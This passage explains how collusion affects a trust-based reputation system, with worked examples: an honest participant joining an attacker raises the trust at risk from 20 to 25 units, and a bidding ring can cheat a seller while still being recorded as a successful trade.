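The limits depend on who is honest. If Sven joins the attacker, his link to it no longer protects anyone, and the cut becomes Rosa's 15 units of trust in Sven plus Tara's 10 in the attacker. The amount at risk rises from 20 to 25, although nobody has created a new name or extended more trust. In Anduin, if one established provider joins the attacker, the attacker can cheaply inflate its ratings as seen by every buyer who has ever paid that provider.

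Dishonest participants who work together still cannot steal more than the trust honest agents have placed in the group. But a bidding ring doesn't need to break any promises. If Karl stays out of an auction so that Jana can win the item cheaply, they cheat the seller, but Jana pays what she owes and the seller delivers the item. AgentValve would therefore record a successful trade and increase the trust between Jana and the seller.
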